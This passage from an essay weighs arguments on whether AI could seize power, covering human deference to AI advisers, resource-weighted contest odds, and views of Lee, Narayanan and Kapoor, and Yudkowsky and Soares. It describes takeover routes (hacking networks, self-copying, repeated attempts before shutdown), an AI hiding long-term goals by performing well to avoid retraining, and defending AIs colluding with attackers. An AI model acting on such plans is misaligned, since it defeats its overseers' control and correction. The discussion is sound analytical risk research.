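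People can avoid these losses if they know when to defer to AI. Suppose an AI adviser is right about 70% of decisions and the chief executive about 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. If she always follows the AI, her firm makes the right decision 70% of the time. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, without being able to tell which ones it got wrong, the firm is right only 65% of the time. She can do better than 70% only if she can recognise some of the AI's mistakes. For decisions that take ten years to play out, she will hardly ever find out whether she was right to overrule it.

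The evidence on teams therefore gives only limited support to the competition claim. A human-led firm can match an all-AI firm by following equally good AI advice, but its human leader may not improve its decisions. She may still matter because she chooses the firm's purpose and can replace an AI adviser that works against the firm.

### Scenarios of AI taking power

If the competition claim is true, it weakens forecasts in which an AI wins by scheming further ahead than anyone else. The plans Barak and Edelman have in mind involve setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. An AI that planned no better than its human-led opponents would probably make mistakes in carrying out such a plan, and its opponents would have AI to help them notice.

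The journalist Timothy Lee points out in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025) that chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Brilliant physicists helped the Allies build the atomic bomb, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept the power because only governments could mobilise the resources the project needed.

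We can add resources to the contest formula by multiplying them by skill. If an AI is twice as skilled as its opponents but has a hundredth of their resources, its chance of winning is 17% when m is 0.4, 2% when m is 1, and practically zero when m is 20. So a contest that strongly rewards small advantages also strongly favors whoever already has a large one. A weak challenger does better when luck matters more, especially if it can keep trying. Fifty independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once 64% of the time, so the AI's overall chance depends heavily on whether people can find it and shut it down after its first failure.

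Lee also notes that a person playing against a chess engine can avoid humiliation by running a copy of the engine and playing its moves. He thinks the relevant question is whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI", and he expects rival companies to catch up with any leader within months. His argument therefore relies on a forecast about the AI industry rather than intelligence, and it could fail if one company pulled far ahead or if the second-best AI couldn't be trusted either.

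Lee's earlier essay for Understanding AI, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), argued that a lack of knowledge limits most real projects more than a lack of computing power does. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and armies and start-ups also have to learn by trying things. Much of the knowledge they need is scattered among people and private databases, a problem the economist Friedrich Hayek described in markets in 1945. Lee therefore expected many AIs with different strengths and no single winner. He raised the problem of trial and error with Nick Bostrom, who replied that a smarter designer could reduce testing by choosing designs that are robust to uncertainty and fit together like Lego bricks.

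Some evidence now supports Bostrom's side. In the TasteVal study of AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human experts. Lee had also suspected in 2023 that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks once it reached the frontier of human knowledge, and this result counts against that view in at least one field. But a project that needs half as many experiments must still run the rest, and some experiments take years.

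The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion similar to Barak and Edelman's in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In their view, human power has always come from using tools, so it makes little sense to compare AI with people who have no tools. People may stay in control and still have few decisions to make. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook.

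Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. The forecasting prediction looks doubtful now that AI systems have matched superforecasters and won a major tournament. But matching people falls short of outperforming them, and those results cover short horizons and include few tests against human teams that also use AI.

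Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject its conclusion but consider the book the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts one part of that case, that a superintelligence able to form and carry out long-term plans could probably kill everyone if it didn't specifically want people to live well.

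Yudkowsky and Soares's case may not depend on long-range scheming, however. In passages that Lee quotes, they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", and could then build self-replicating factories. That would be engineering, which Barak and Edelman count among the short-term tasks where they expect AI to excel. Lee objects that living things are too complex for anyone to design without slow experiments, but this would apply equally to an AI with no long-term strategy.

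A reader made the same point to Barak and Edelman, arguing that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning will avoid long plans and use simple ones that draw on its strengths. The reader imagined it hacking into computer networks, copying itself onto as many machines as possible, and then designing technology that lets it do without people. This plan is simple, though each stage is a hard technical problem.

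Barak and Edelman would answer that people will have equally good short-term AIs for defence. They suggest using AI to write provably secure software, which would also protect against human criminals. One critic agreed that defenders might win in computer security even against much more capable attackers, but thought other targets would be harder to protect. The critic worried most that people would come to depend on AI to contain AI. If the same training flaws affected many systems, the defending AIs might join the attackers.

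The critic also argued that an AI could acquire long-term aims without being especially good at pursuing them. Suppose an AI develops a long-term goal during training, such as gaining influence. If it understands that training will alter it whenever it performs badly, it has a reason to do its short-term tasks well to keep that goal. Its behaviour then looks the same as that of an AI that only wants to do the tasks. The critic estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes. The critic also told Barak and Edelman that it could happen even to an AI that is worse than people at long-term reasoning.

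Edelman found the story plausible but speculative. He expected training to favour an AI that simply learns to do the task, because it can improve with practice, while one with a hidden goal has to work out each time how to perform well. He also said that people could still rely on short-term AIs unless hidden goals appeared "all the time". The critic agreed that the situation would be much better if hidden goals appeared only in some systems, but warned that developers might not be able to tell which ones.
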